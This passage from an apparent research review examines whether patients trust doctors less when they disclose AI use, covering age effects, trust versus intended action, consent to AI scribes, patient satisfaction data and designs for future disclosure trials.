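The researchers compared high accuracy with low, so the benefit of stating a tool's performance depends on the figure. If a clinic's tool is mediocre, reporting its accuracy honestly will probably reduce trust in it, which is appropriate.

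Clinician oversight mattered more to people who knew little about AI. It raised their probability of trusting the device by 19.3 percentage points, compared with 11.3 points among people who were very or extremely familiar with AI. The participants were well educated (78% had at least a bachelor's degree), so the average effect of oversight could be larger in the general public.

These results are hard to apply to the AI-use penalty, mainly because Zhu and colleagues measured trust in a device, not in a doctor. A patient may find a heart monitor more credible because a doctor checks it and still think less of the doctor for needing it. All the labels also described an AI device, so the experiment shows which information makes such a device more acceptable, but not whether that information makes up for any trust lost by mentioning AI.

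A University of Michigan study comes a little closer to a doctor's practice because it asked about visits. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), the AI's accuracy mattered most, and people were 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit if a clinician was present. Approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, also helped. U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* reports that many respondents were comfortable with AI as a tool but not as the sole decision-maker. This supports the results on oversight and accuracy, but it again concerns whether people accept the AI, not how they rate the doctor.

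### A bare disclosure and a fuller one

Suppose that Dr Marsh examines a mole, thinks a surgeon should remove it, and also runs a photograph of it through a program that looks for skin cancer. A bare disclosure would be:

"I used AI to help diagnose your mole."

A fuller one might be:

"I examined your mole and told you what I thought before I looked at the program's result. Its result matched mine. I check its result every time, and I make the final decision. The FDA has cleared it for this use. In tests, it found 95 of every 100 melanomas and wrongly flagged 20 of every 100 harmless moles. The program had no information about your mother's melanoma, so I took that into account myself. I'm trained to use it."

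The facts about the program are invented. The evidence for the added phrases varies:

| Added phrase | Status | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She gave her own view before looking | Experimental support | Eye consultations in Germany, with ratings of the doctor and the decisions |
| The program agreed | Experimental support, from a small study | Session with a simulated doctor |
| She checks the result and decides | Experimental support for AI tools, plausible for doctors | Smartwatch labels and the Michigan study of AI-assisted visits |
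| The FDA has cleared the program | Experimental support for AI tools, plausible for doctors | The same two studies |
| How accurate it was in tests | Experimental support for AI tools if the figures are good, plausible for doctors | The same two studies |
| She considered the family history | Only plausible | Comments by participants in Germany |
| She has had training | Only plausible | Comments by participants in Germany |

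None of these experiments compared a bare disclosure with a full statement like this one from the same doctor. Adding up the separate effects would be a mistake, because several of the phrases give the patient the same reassurance, that a doctor has done the thinking. The Duke experiment suggests that the possible gain is modest where the label does little harm, as in messages to patients.

The fuller statement is also long for someone who has just heard that she may have cancer. Participants in Zhu and colleagues' study mostly rated the labels as easy to read, but in 27% of ratings they agreed that reading the label was too mentally demanding. Dr Marsh could say the first three sentences aloud and put the test results and the FDA clearance on a sheet for the patient to take home. The sentences with the most direct evidence are among those three.

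### The statement has to be true

A fuller statement must also be true of the doctor's practice. Dr Marsh can't say that she judged first if the program displays its suggestion as soon as the photograph opens, or that she checks every result if on busy afternoons she only glances at them. Any FDA clearance she cites has to cover the way she uses the program, and any accuracy figures should come from patients like hers. If she tells patients when the program's suggestion matches her judgement, she should also tell them when it doesn't, because otherwise they may give the matches too much weight.

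Participants in these experiments had to accept the description of the doctor as true, as real patients mostly do. A false statement could therefore earn as much trust as a true one, even though the doctor hadn't taken the precaution that makes the trust reasonable. Dr Marsh could guard against this by entering her own diagnosis in the patient's record before she opens the program. The clinic could then use the times in the record to check whether she judges first.

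## Why younger adults may react more strongly

In the October 2026 experiment, participants under 45 penalised AI-using doctors more than older participants did. This is surprising because younger adults tend to be more familiar with AI. The finding is uncertain because it comes from an unplanned analysis and other evidence on age is mixed.

### How firm the age result is

Reis and colleagues compared the two age groups on their ten outcomes. The penalty was larger among younger participants on nine of them (F ≥ 5.82, p ≤ 0.016). There was no sign of a difference on the tenth, seeking a second opinion (F < 1).

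If the two age groups were about equal in size, an F of 5.82 means that their penalties differed by roughly a third of a standard deviation. The average penalty was d = 0.57 for following the doctor's treatment plan, so it would be about 0.74 for younger participants and 0.40 for older ones. For the price people would pay, the average was 0.22, so the penalties would be about 0.39 and 0.06. These are the smallest gaps that fit the published F values, so the older group's penalties may have been even smaller. Reis and colleagues call the penalties "more pronounced" below 45, which implies that older people penalised AI use too, but they do not report whether the older group's penalty was statistically significant on its own.

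Nine results out of ten are weaker evidence here than nine independent results would be, because the same people gave all ten answers and the outcomes overlap. If they overlapped completely, they would amount to a single outcome, and chance alone would produce a pattern this strong 1.6% of the time. The researchers also looked at participants' gender and race, and with three characteristics, the chance that at least one produces such a pattern rises to about 5% (1 − 0.984³). The outcomes overlap only partly, so a fluke is less likely than that.

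The researchers did not correct these p-values for the number of tests. If the ten age comparisons were the only tests, all nine results would pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, because the ninth-smallest p-value would only have to be at most 0.045. Adding the same comparisons for gender and race brings the total to 30 tests and lowers that threshold to 0.015, which the largest of the nine p-values could slightly exceed.

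The age cutoff is another weakness. Reis and colleagues split the sample at 45 because that fits common definitions of young adults, but this groups 18-year-olds with 44-year-olds and separates people aged 44 and 46. A different cutoff might have given a different result. The analysis also left out anyone who did not describe themselves as White, Black or Asian, so it covered at most 869 of the 1,030 participants.

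### Age in other studies

In contrast, the larger experiment by Chen and Cui, with 1,762 US adults, found that aversion to a doctor who uses AI was similar at all ages. It also didn't vary significantly with pairs of characteristics, such as age and education together. A sample that large should usually reveal a gap of a third of a standard deviation between younger and older participants. The Duke survey found no demographic differences in the effect of its AI label either. However, Chen and Cui collected their data 17 months before Reis and colleagues did, and an age difference could have emerged in the meantime.

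*Physician versus patient use of AI for diabetes prevention* (Carmona Clavijo, Nong and colleagues, 2026) reports a national US survey from April and May 2025 that fits the October result better. In it, 1,939 adults imagined being at risk of type 2 diabetes. In one situation, the doctor reviewed and updated a treatment plan drafted by an AI tool. In the other, patients used an AI chatbot themselves for advice on diet and exercise. The table gives older adults' odds of being comfortable with each situation, relative to adults under 30.

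| Age | Doctor uses AI | Patient uses a chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30–44 | 1.49 | 0.89 |
| 45–59 | 1.57 | 0.92 |
| 60 or over | 2.32 | 0.96 |

The youngest adults were the least comfortable with a doctor using AI, but about as comfortable as everyone else with using a chatbot. People aged 30–44 and 45–59 gave almost the same answers about the doctor, so there doesn't seem to be a divide at 45.

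After the researchers adjusted for education, race, trust in the health system and other attitudes, the odds ratio for the oldest group fell from 2.32 to 1.40 and was no longer statistically significant. The original difference could still be real. If young people are uneasy partly because they trust the health system less, adjusting for trust removes that part of the difference. The survey is only indirect evidence about the penalty, because nobody rated a doctor who worked without AI.

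### Whether familiarity makes people more sceptical

Reis and colleagues suggest that younger people know AI better and are therefore more aware of its limits, especially in a sensitive area like health care. They cite *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). In its data from 27 countries and six further studies, people who knew less about AI were generally more inclined to use it. Most people expect the opposite, and all 36 executives surveyed at a European insurer said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

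Tully and colleagues attribute the link to awe. People who know little about AI find it magical when a machine seems to have a sense of humour or feelings, and that awe makes them want to use AI. People who understand how AI works feel less of it.

Reis and colleagues propose a different explanation. In the studies by Tully and colleagues, people with higher AI literacy generally considered AI more capable and more ethical, and feared it less. They were still less keen on it, so awareness of its faults can't be the reason.

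The link also reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, where people who knew more about AI were more receptive to it. Medicine includes tasks that look like calculation, such as measuring a tumour on a scan, and tasks that seem to need human understanding, such as helping a patient decide whether to risk an operation. The experiment's advertisements mentioned "diagnostics and therapy", which could suggest either kind.

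The link may also not hold for every kind of AI product. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the one study by Tully and colleagues that measured people's past use of AI products. For image generators, health apps and other products that don't centre on text, the odds of having used one were about a third lower for each standard deviation of extra literacy (odds ratio 0.68). For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was weak and depended on which other characteristics the analysis accounted for. Writing assistants are probably closest to what people imagine when they read that a doctor uses AI.

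Chen and Cui tested familiarity most directly, by asking participants how often they used AI and how much they knew about it. The penalty was smaller among people who used AI often (p < 0.001). It was larger among those who said they knew a lot about it, but not significantly so (p = 0.08). The results differed in direction even though people who used AI more also tended to report knowing more about it (r = 0.61). Chen and Cui suggest that some people overestimate what they know and underestimate what AI can do. If young people differ from older people mainly in using AI more, then based on these results, the penalty should be smaller among them.

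In surveys, too, people with more experience of AI tend to be more accepting of it. Handler, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Your doctor may already be using AI*, describe a Stanford-led national survey in which only about a quarter of US adults were comfortable with health care providers using AI. Education and experience with AI were the characteristics that repeatedly separated favourable from unfavourable views. Among people who had used AI for their own health care, 36.6% trusted it a lot or a great deal to interpret test results or scans, compared with 10.4% of other people. The researchers point out that people may use AI because they already trust it, so experience may not be the cause.

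Patients who call themselves AI experts also view it more favourably. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports that 77.3% of them were confident that AI would improve health care, compared with 48.5% of all patients.

One result of the October experiment also counts against the idea that young people react to AI's mistakes. If they were especially worried about a wrong diagnosis, they should have been more likely to want a second opinion, but this was the only outcome on which age made no difference. This is only one question, though, and some younger participants may have planned to get their second opinion from a chatbot.

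Reis and colleagues could examine the familiarity explanation with their existing data, because they asked participants how often they use AI tools. If familiarity is the reason, the age difference should shrink after controlling for AI use. Participants answered the question after seeing the advertisements, but an advertisement is unlikely to change a habit like AI use much.

### Explanations without direct evidence

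Younger adults are less likely to have a regular doctor. Someone who has seen the same doctor for 20 years may read any doctor's advertisement with some goodwill, while someone who mostly goes to walk-in clinics can judge only by the advertisement. The age difference shrank when Carmona Clavijo and colleagues adjusted for trust and other attitudes, which is compatible with this explanation. However, the doctors in the October experiment were strangers to all the participants, and nobody has tested whether having a regular doctor changes the penalty.

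The age difference may instead come from the control condition, in which the doctor promises never to use AI. Younger readers may have been more impressed by this promise, perhaps because they assume that most doctors now use AI. That could explain the difference even if younger readers object to AI use no more than older readers do. There is no evidence for or against this explanation, because every version in the experiment mentioned AI.

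In other research, Generation Z has reported lower intentions to follow medical advice from all sources. That general reluctance would not explain the result, because it would lower the ratings of both kinds of doctor and leave the gap between them unchanged.

### Trusting a chatbot but not a doctor who uses one

Young people can trust AI a lot and still think less of a doctor for using it. *Generative AI use before medical visits* (Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz, 2026) surveyed 1,044 Polish adults, mostly recruited through Instagram, in March and April 2026. Among the 880 who had used AI for health questions, average trust in it was highest at ages 25 to 34, at 4.21 out of 5. It was 4.09 at ages 18 to 24, 2.91 at 35 to 44, and 1.76 at 65 or over.

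The researchers also asked whom people would trust more if a doctor's diagnosis contradicted the AI's. The doctor was chosen by 94%, 6% were undecided, and nobody chose the AI, not even those who trusted AI most. The sample over-represents people who spend time online and included only 33 AI users aged 65 or over, so the exact size of the age difference is unreliable.

These answers are compatible with a large penalty because using a chatbot and choosing a doctor involve different comparisons. A young woman who asks a chatbot about a rash at midnight compares it with a web search or waiting until morning. When she chooses a doctor, she compares one doctor with another. She can also see what she typed into the chatbot and ask it again, but she can't see what a doctor asked it or how carefully the doctor read the answer.

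She may also wonder what the doctor adds. Suppose she rates a chatbot's advice at 7 out of 10 and a doctor's own judgement at 9. If she thinks Dr Marsh only passes on a program's answers, she will rate Dr Marsh's advice at 7 too, and she can get that at home for free. Her grandfather may rate the same advice at only 5, but he would never consult a chatbot, so without Dr Marsh he would get no advice. He therefore has more reason than she does to book an appointment, even though he trusts AI less.

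This explanation has some indirect support. Of the 880 Polish AI users, 59% had consulted AI before a medical visit, so many patients may already have a chatbot's answer when they see a doctor. In the focus groups described in *Children and adolescents’ views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare*, some participants felt that using AI could make a doctor seem less competent and the consultation less valuable. But these participants were younger than anyone in the October experiment, and focus groups can't show how common a view is.

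This explanation fits the finding that younger people were less willing to book, pay, travel or wait. It doesn't explain as easily why they also rated the doctor as less warm, though people who see no point in visiting a doctor may rate that doctor lower on everything.

### What a confirmatory experiment would need

A new experiment should treat age as a continuous variable. For each participant, the researchers would estimate

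rating = a + b × AI + c × age + k × (AI × age)

where AI is 1 if the doctor uses it and 0 if not. The number k measures how much the effect of AI use changes with each year of age, and a positive k means that the penalty shrinks as people get older. The researchers should preregister the test of k on one main outcome, such as choosing the doctor for the next appointment. They should also check for a curve, because the answers collected by Carmona Clavijo and colleagues do not change evenly with age.

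The experiment would need about 1,150 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a third of a standard deviation between the younger and older halves of the sample. Unplanned analyses tend to overestimate the differences they find, so it would be safer to plan for a gap half that size, which would require about 4,600 people.

To learn why age matters, researchers should measure participants' experience with AI before showing them an advertisement. They should ask how often participants use AI and test what they know about it, because Chen and Cui found signs that use and knowledge have opposite effects. They should also ask whether participants have a regular doctor and whether they think a chatbot could have given them the same advice. Including an advertisement that doesn't mention AI would let researchers distinguish punishment from reward in each age group.

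Measuring people's experience with AI can't show that experience causes the stronger reaction, because people who use AI a lot differ in other ways too. A better test would give a random half of the participants accurate information about the mistakes medical AI makes. If awareness of AI's limits explains the age difference, the information should increase the penalty mainly among older people, because younger people would already know it.

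Researchers can't tell from an experiment run at a single date, even a large one, whether younger adults react more strongly because of their age or their generation. If the reason is their age, their reaction should soften as they get older and see doctors more often. If the reason is their generation, clinics will see the reaction more often as that generation ages and needs more care. Researchers could find out which it is by repeating the experiment every few years and following people born in the same years.

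## Whether lower trust changes what patients do

A clinic might accept slightly lower ratings if patients still booked appointments and took their medicine. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether they would. Reis and colleagues found their largest effect on willingness to follow the doctor's treatment plan. In the German eye-clinic experiments, willingness to follow advice did not change reliably, even when trust fell. A US study published in November 2026 also found a clear loss of trust with hardly any change in what people said they would do.

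### Six medical scenarios and three sources of advice

Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, surveyed 1,185 US adults from an opt-in online panel in June and July 2024, with quotas for sex, education and generation. Each participant read six medical scenarios in which a recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a risk calculator, or a doctor with AI. A risk calculator is a simple formula that estimates a patient's risk of, say, a stroke from facts such as age and smoking. Each participant saw each source twice, in a combination chosen at random.

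Five of the recommendations were for the participants themselves: a lung biopsy after a suspicious X-ray, a colonoscopy because of a high risk of cancer, a psychiatric evaluation for possible depression, a vaccine against RSV (a respiratory virus), and going home from the emergency room because the risk from heart failure was low. In the sixth scenario, participants had to decide about treatment for a loved one in intensive care who showed warning signs of sepsis.

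After each scenario, participants rated how likely they were to act on the recommendation and how much they trusted it. At the end, they chose their preferred source for each illness.

### Reading the odds ratios

Rossi and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, as Zhu and colleagues did for the smartwatch labels. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 80 people in 100 would have the biopsy, the odds are 80/20 = 4. An odds ratio of 0.5 would halve the odds to 2, but the share who would have the biopsy would fall from 80% to 67%, rather than halving to 40%.

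The table compares people who trusted the recommendation with those who distrusted it, and people likely to act with those unlikely to. It leaves out neutral and undecided answers.

| Comparison | Trust: odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Intended action: odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor alone, against doctor with risk calculator | 1.35 (1.13–1.61) | 0.88 (0.75–1.04) |
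| Doctor with AI, against doctor with risk calculator | 0.59 (0.50–0.69) | 0.84 (0.72–0.99) |
| Doctor with AI, against doctor alone (calculated) | 0.44 | 0.95 |

The last row is the closest measure of the AI-use penalty. It comes from dividing the second row by the first (0.59 / 1.35 and 0.84 / 0.88). Adding AI to the doctor more than halved the odds of trust but hardly changed the odds of acting.

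Percentages make the contrast easier to see. The published model takes as its reference case a White man of the baby boom generation, with average scores on the study's other measures, who is reading about sepsis. His chances work out as follows:

| Reference case | Doctor alone | Doctor with risk calculator | Doctor with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusts the recommendation | 90% | 86% | 79% |
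| Is likely to act on it | 87% | 89% | 87% |

Rossi and colleagues write that AI did not change people's stated likelihood of acting. That is fair for the comparison with a doctor alone, but their figures show a small drop compared with the risk calculator (p = 0.03). A rough conversion to Cohen's d gives a drop of about 0.4 in trust and probably no more than 0.1 in intended action. In October 2026, the effect on following the treatment plan was 0.57.

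People's willingness to act depended far more on what was recommended than on the source of the recommendation. In the reference case, the chance of acting was 89% in the sepsis scenario, 65% for going home with heart failure and 69% for the psychiatric evaluation (odds ratios of 0.24 and 0.29 compared with sepsis). People trusted the advice to have a colonoscopy more than the advice about sepsis (odds ratio 1.40), but they were no more inclined to follow it (0.80, p = 0.08).

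Generation Z, born from 1997 on, had lower odds of intending to act than baby boomers (0.61, interval 0.46 to 0.81). That result combines all three sources, so it describes a general reluctance to follow medical advice. Their trust was not reliably lower (0.80, interval 0.57 to 1.14). Rossi and colleagues did not test whether AI made a bigger difference to this generation, so their data are not evidence for or against the age difference that Reis and colleagues found.

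### Why people would act on advice they trust less

The wording of the questions may be part of the answer. In the AI scenarios, participants rated statements such as "I trust the doctor and AI to make a recommendation". Someone who trusts the doctor but not the software would have to disagree, but could still decide to have the biopsy because the doctor advised it. The definitions may also have lowered trust, because they described risk calculators as easy to explain and AI as sometimes unable to explain its predictions.

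The participants' written comments suggest that much of the distrust was vague. Worries about errors were about as common for risk calculators (9.1% of comments) as for AI (8.5%), but general remarks about trust or distrust were five times as common for AI (8.8% against 1.7%). One person wrote, "I'll never have faith in a machine!" A feeling like that may lower a patient's trust rating without outweighing their concern about a shadow on a chest X-ray.

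The difference from the October experiment probably comes more from what people lose by refusing. A reader can turn down a doctor in an advertisement and lose nothing, because plenty of other doctors advertise, but a patient who turns down a biopsy may leave a cancer untreated. The October readers also had no actual plan to consider, so they may have answered the question about following one based on little more than their opinion of the doctor. Participants in the study by Rossi and colleagues had a specific recommendation to weigh.

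Participants' preferences support this explanation. When they could choose a source, only 18% to 21% chose the doctor with AI, depending on the illness. They most often chose the doctor with a risk calculator (46% to 54%), except for depression, where a doctor working alone was slightly more popular. Few people chose AI when they had other options, but it made little difference when the alternative was to ignore the advice. If that holds outside surveys, the penalty for using AI should affect which doctor people choose more than whether they use treatments. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same people both tasks.

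The control condition's promise never to use AI is a weaker explanation. It may have widened the gap in October, but willingness to make an appointment also fell in the July 2025 experiment, which included no such promise.

### What trust has to do with health

All of these answers are stated intentions. Research on trust in general gives some idea of how much a loss of trust might affect patients' behavior and health. *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues, 2017) combined 47 studies that used an established questionnaire to measure patients' trust in a doctor, nurse or other clinician. The studies covered 34,817 people, and none concerned AI.

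The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that trust and the outcome are unrelated.

| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with trust (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | 15 | 0.57 (0.49 to 0.64) |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.18 (0.14 to 0.22) |
| Health behaviour, such as taking medicines or attending screening | 21 | 0.14 (0.10 to 0.19) |
| Symptoms as patients report them (higher means fewer) | 13 | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) |
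| Observer-rated outcomes, such as a clinician's diagnosis | 2 | 0.10 (−0.16 to 0.36) |
| Objective measures, such as blood pressure or blood sugar | 15 | −0.02 (−0.08 to 0.03) |

Patients who trust their doctor more are much more satisfied. They also say that they look after themselves slightly better, but people who like their doctor may just be more inclined to describe themselves as good patients. Blood pressure and blood sugar are no better in patients with more trust.

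These correlations allow a rough estimate of what the AI-use penalty could do. In the July 2025 advertisements, AI lowered ratings of trustworthiness by about 0.3 standard deviations. If a loss of that size carried through fully, the expected changes would be

satisfaction: 0.3 × 0.57 = 0.17 standard deviations

health behaviour: 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.04 standard deviations

The second effect is too small for most studies to detect. Even that estimate may be too high, because it assumes that trust causes the behaviour. Most of the studies measured both at the same time, so the cause could run the other way if patients who feel better give their doctor the credit. Only four studies measured trust first. Their combined correlation was similar to the overall one (0.23 against 0.24) but too imprecise to rule out zero. Birkhäuer and colleagues also saw signs that the published results were biased upwards.

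They suggest that an effect on objective measures might be hard to find because trust may first change whether patients take their medicine, and only later their blood pressure, which a survey at a single date would miss. The studies also took place in health care settings, so they could not count people who had distrusted a doctor and gone elsewhere. This second gap matters more for the AI-use penalty.

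### Who refuses AI in real clinics

Patients can decide whether to allow an AI scribe, and most British GPs who ask for consent report few refusals. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, found that consent depends heavily on what patients are told first. They surveyed 103 patients of NYU Langone Health in New York who had already had a visit with an AI scribe. After a brief description of the software, 81.6% consented. Only 55.3% did when the description also covered the AI's features, data storage and the involvement of companies.

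The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two descriptions, and it is easier to agree in a survey than to agree or refuse in front of a doctor. Still, a drop of 26 percentage points suggests that some consent in clinics depends on patients being told little about the software. It also makes refusal rates hard to compare between clinics that explain the software differently.

Patients can also accept the scribe but say less. In the same survey, 35% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health if the software was recording, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illegal activity. A doctor who doesn't hear about a patient's drug use may prescribe something dangerous, and the clinic would not see the problem in its consent figures. These survey answers are also predictions, so comparing what patients disclose in recorded and unrecorded visits would be useful.

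Hospital records are better evidence of what people do. In *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital*, Godsey, Galloway and colleagues (2026) examined the consent records of 9,522 patients at the Mayo Clinic in Florida. The hospital had asked to monitor them in their rooms with cameras and sensors, which is more intrusive than recording a conversation. Only 1.9% refused or later withdrew their consent, and another 2.2% had no completed form. Refusal was more common at ages 18 to 44 (3.2%) than at 75 or over (1.3%).

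The age pattern resembles the one Reis and colleagues found, although it may reflect younger people's feelings about cameras rather than about AI. The low refusal rates also don't prove that patients approved. Patients usually saw the form during registration, when some were acutely ill, and Godsey and colleagues warn that a recorded yes doesn't show that a patient understood the question or felt free to say no.

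A survey at Stanford suggests how far patients' consent to AI can exceed their approval of it. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,202 patients after visits with a scribe. Clinicians had to tell patients about the recording, and patients could decline it. None of the respondents had declined, yet 18.9% said they would not want the scribe at their next visit with the same clinician, while 73.6% would. Some may have changed their minds after trying it, and others may have disliked the idea from the start but not wanted to object. Six in ten respondents were at least 70, and the response rate is unknown, so the percentages may not hold for patients in general.

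### Patient ratings after real visits

Patient satisfaction scores have so far stayed level or risen slightly when clinics introduced AI scribes. They might have fallen if hearing about AI damaged patients' opinion of their doctors. Davis, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Documentation and Patient Satisfaction in Outpatient Care*, compared ratings of 49 clinicians in Rochester, New York, before and after they adopted a scribe. On a 100-point scale, ratings of the clinician's concern for patients' worries rose from 94.3 to 96.2 (p = 0.01). The overall rating and the likelihood of recommending the clinician each rose by about one point, which could be chance. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements at those clinics could explain the rise. Ratings of concern also rose more among clinicians who used the scribe for less than half of their visits, the opposite of what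 one would expect if the scribe had caused the rise.

Larger studies have compared visits with and without an AI scribe. *The Effect of Ambient Listening Technology on the Patient Experience* (Patel, Stout and colleagues, 2026) covers surveys from 8,120 patients at Emory University's clinics. Patients whose clinician used a scribe were slightly more satisfied with the time they got (odds ratio 1.13, p = 0.033), but this difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the six ratings tested. The other five ratings did not differ. A conference abstract from AMIA, *Patient Perspectives on Ambient AI* (2026), reports that Sutter Health researchers analysed about 50,000 patient surveys and found no significant link between scribes and patients' likelihood to recommend.

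*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found a more favourable result in emergency departments, where 82.0% of patients gave the top score for listening after visits with a scribe, compared with 76.6% after visits without one. The likelihood to recommend did not differ significantly here either. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in a single medical group, found no change in satisfaction.

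These results make a large penalty for AI note-taking unlikely among people who already have a doctor. They can't rule out a smaller one, because a scribe also lets the doctor look at the patient instead of the keyboard. If that extra attention raises a rating by two points and the mention of AI lowers it by two, the rating won't change. Visits where the patient refuses the recording are also counted as visits without a scribe, which takes some of the most distrustful people out of the AI group. Satisfaction surveys go only to people who came, so all of these studies miss anyone who read about AI on the clinic's website and booked elsewhere.

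These findings also provide little evidence about AI that suggests a diagnosis, the use that Reis and colleagues advertised. Only 30% of the New York patients were comfortable with scribe software supporting a diagnosis, compared with 63% for routine notes.

### A trial of telling patients

To separate the effect of disclosure from that of the software, researchers would have to randomise which patients are told about the AI. No published trial appears to have done this in real care. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers randomised 238 doctors' access to scribes, but not what their patients were told. Most research on the subject doesn't involve working software. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Shaping the Doctor–Patient Relationship*, Merlo, Sparacino and colleagues (2026) found 21 empirical studies, only six of which concerned AI that doctors or patients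 were using. In November 2026, *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* called for randomised trials of AI-supported communication that measure trust and adherence, and for research on how disclosure changes trust over time.

A trial about industry payments to doctors shows that researchers can test how a disclosure affects what patients do. In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) studied 1,903 patients at a large US hospital whose doctors had each earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. Some patients, chosen at random, learned of the payments in their appointment reminder letters. They missed or cancelled no more appointments than the others. Among the 867 who attended and completed a survey, those told of the payments knew more about them but trusted their doctor and the hospital just as much. It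 made no difference whether the letter explained the risks or the benefits of such payments.

One might expect industry payments to worry patients at least as much as AI does, so the result is mildly reassuring for clinics that disclose AI use. But these patients already had an appointment, and many may have known the doctor, so the trial could not show whether the same information would have put off someone still looking for a doctor.

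A trial on AI should therefore start earlier, with bookings. Dr Marsh's clinic could tell a random half of the visitors to its booking page that its doctors use AI to help with diagnosis. The other half would learn this later, before their first consultation. The doctors would use the same software for everyone, so only the disclosure would differ. If 10% of visitors normally book, the clinic would need about 3,200 visitors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%.

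Measuring the effect on prescriptions and return visits requires a second randomisation, among established patients who haven't seen the line about AI on the website. Following only the people who booked could overstate compliance, because the line might already have driven away the most distrustful patients. Reception staff could give a random half of the established patients a written notice before the consultation, without telling the doctor who had received it. The other half would get the same notice when the follow-up ended.

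The researchers would then use pharmacy records to see who collected a new prescription within 30 days, and clinic records to see who came back for a recommended visit within six months. If 80% normally collect their medicine, detecting a fall to 77% would take about 2,900 patients with a new prescription in each group. Collecting a medicine isn't the same as taking it, so the researchers should also count refills. A short survey at the end could check how many patients had seen the notice.

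An ethics committee would have to approve the delay in telling the second group about the AI, and the law may forbid it. In Texas, HB 149 usually requires disclosure by the date of first service, so clinics there could probably run only the booking part of the study. They could still compare a brief notice with a more detailed one, since both would tell patients about the AI.
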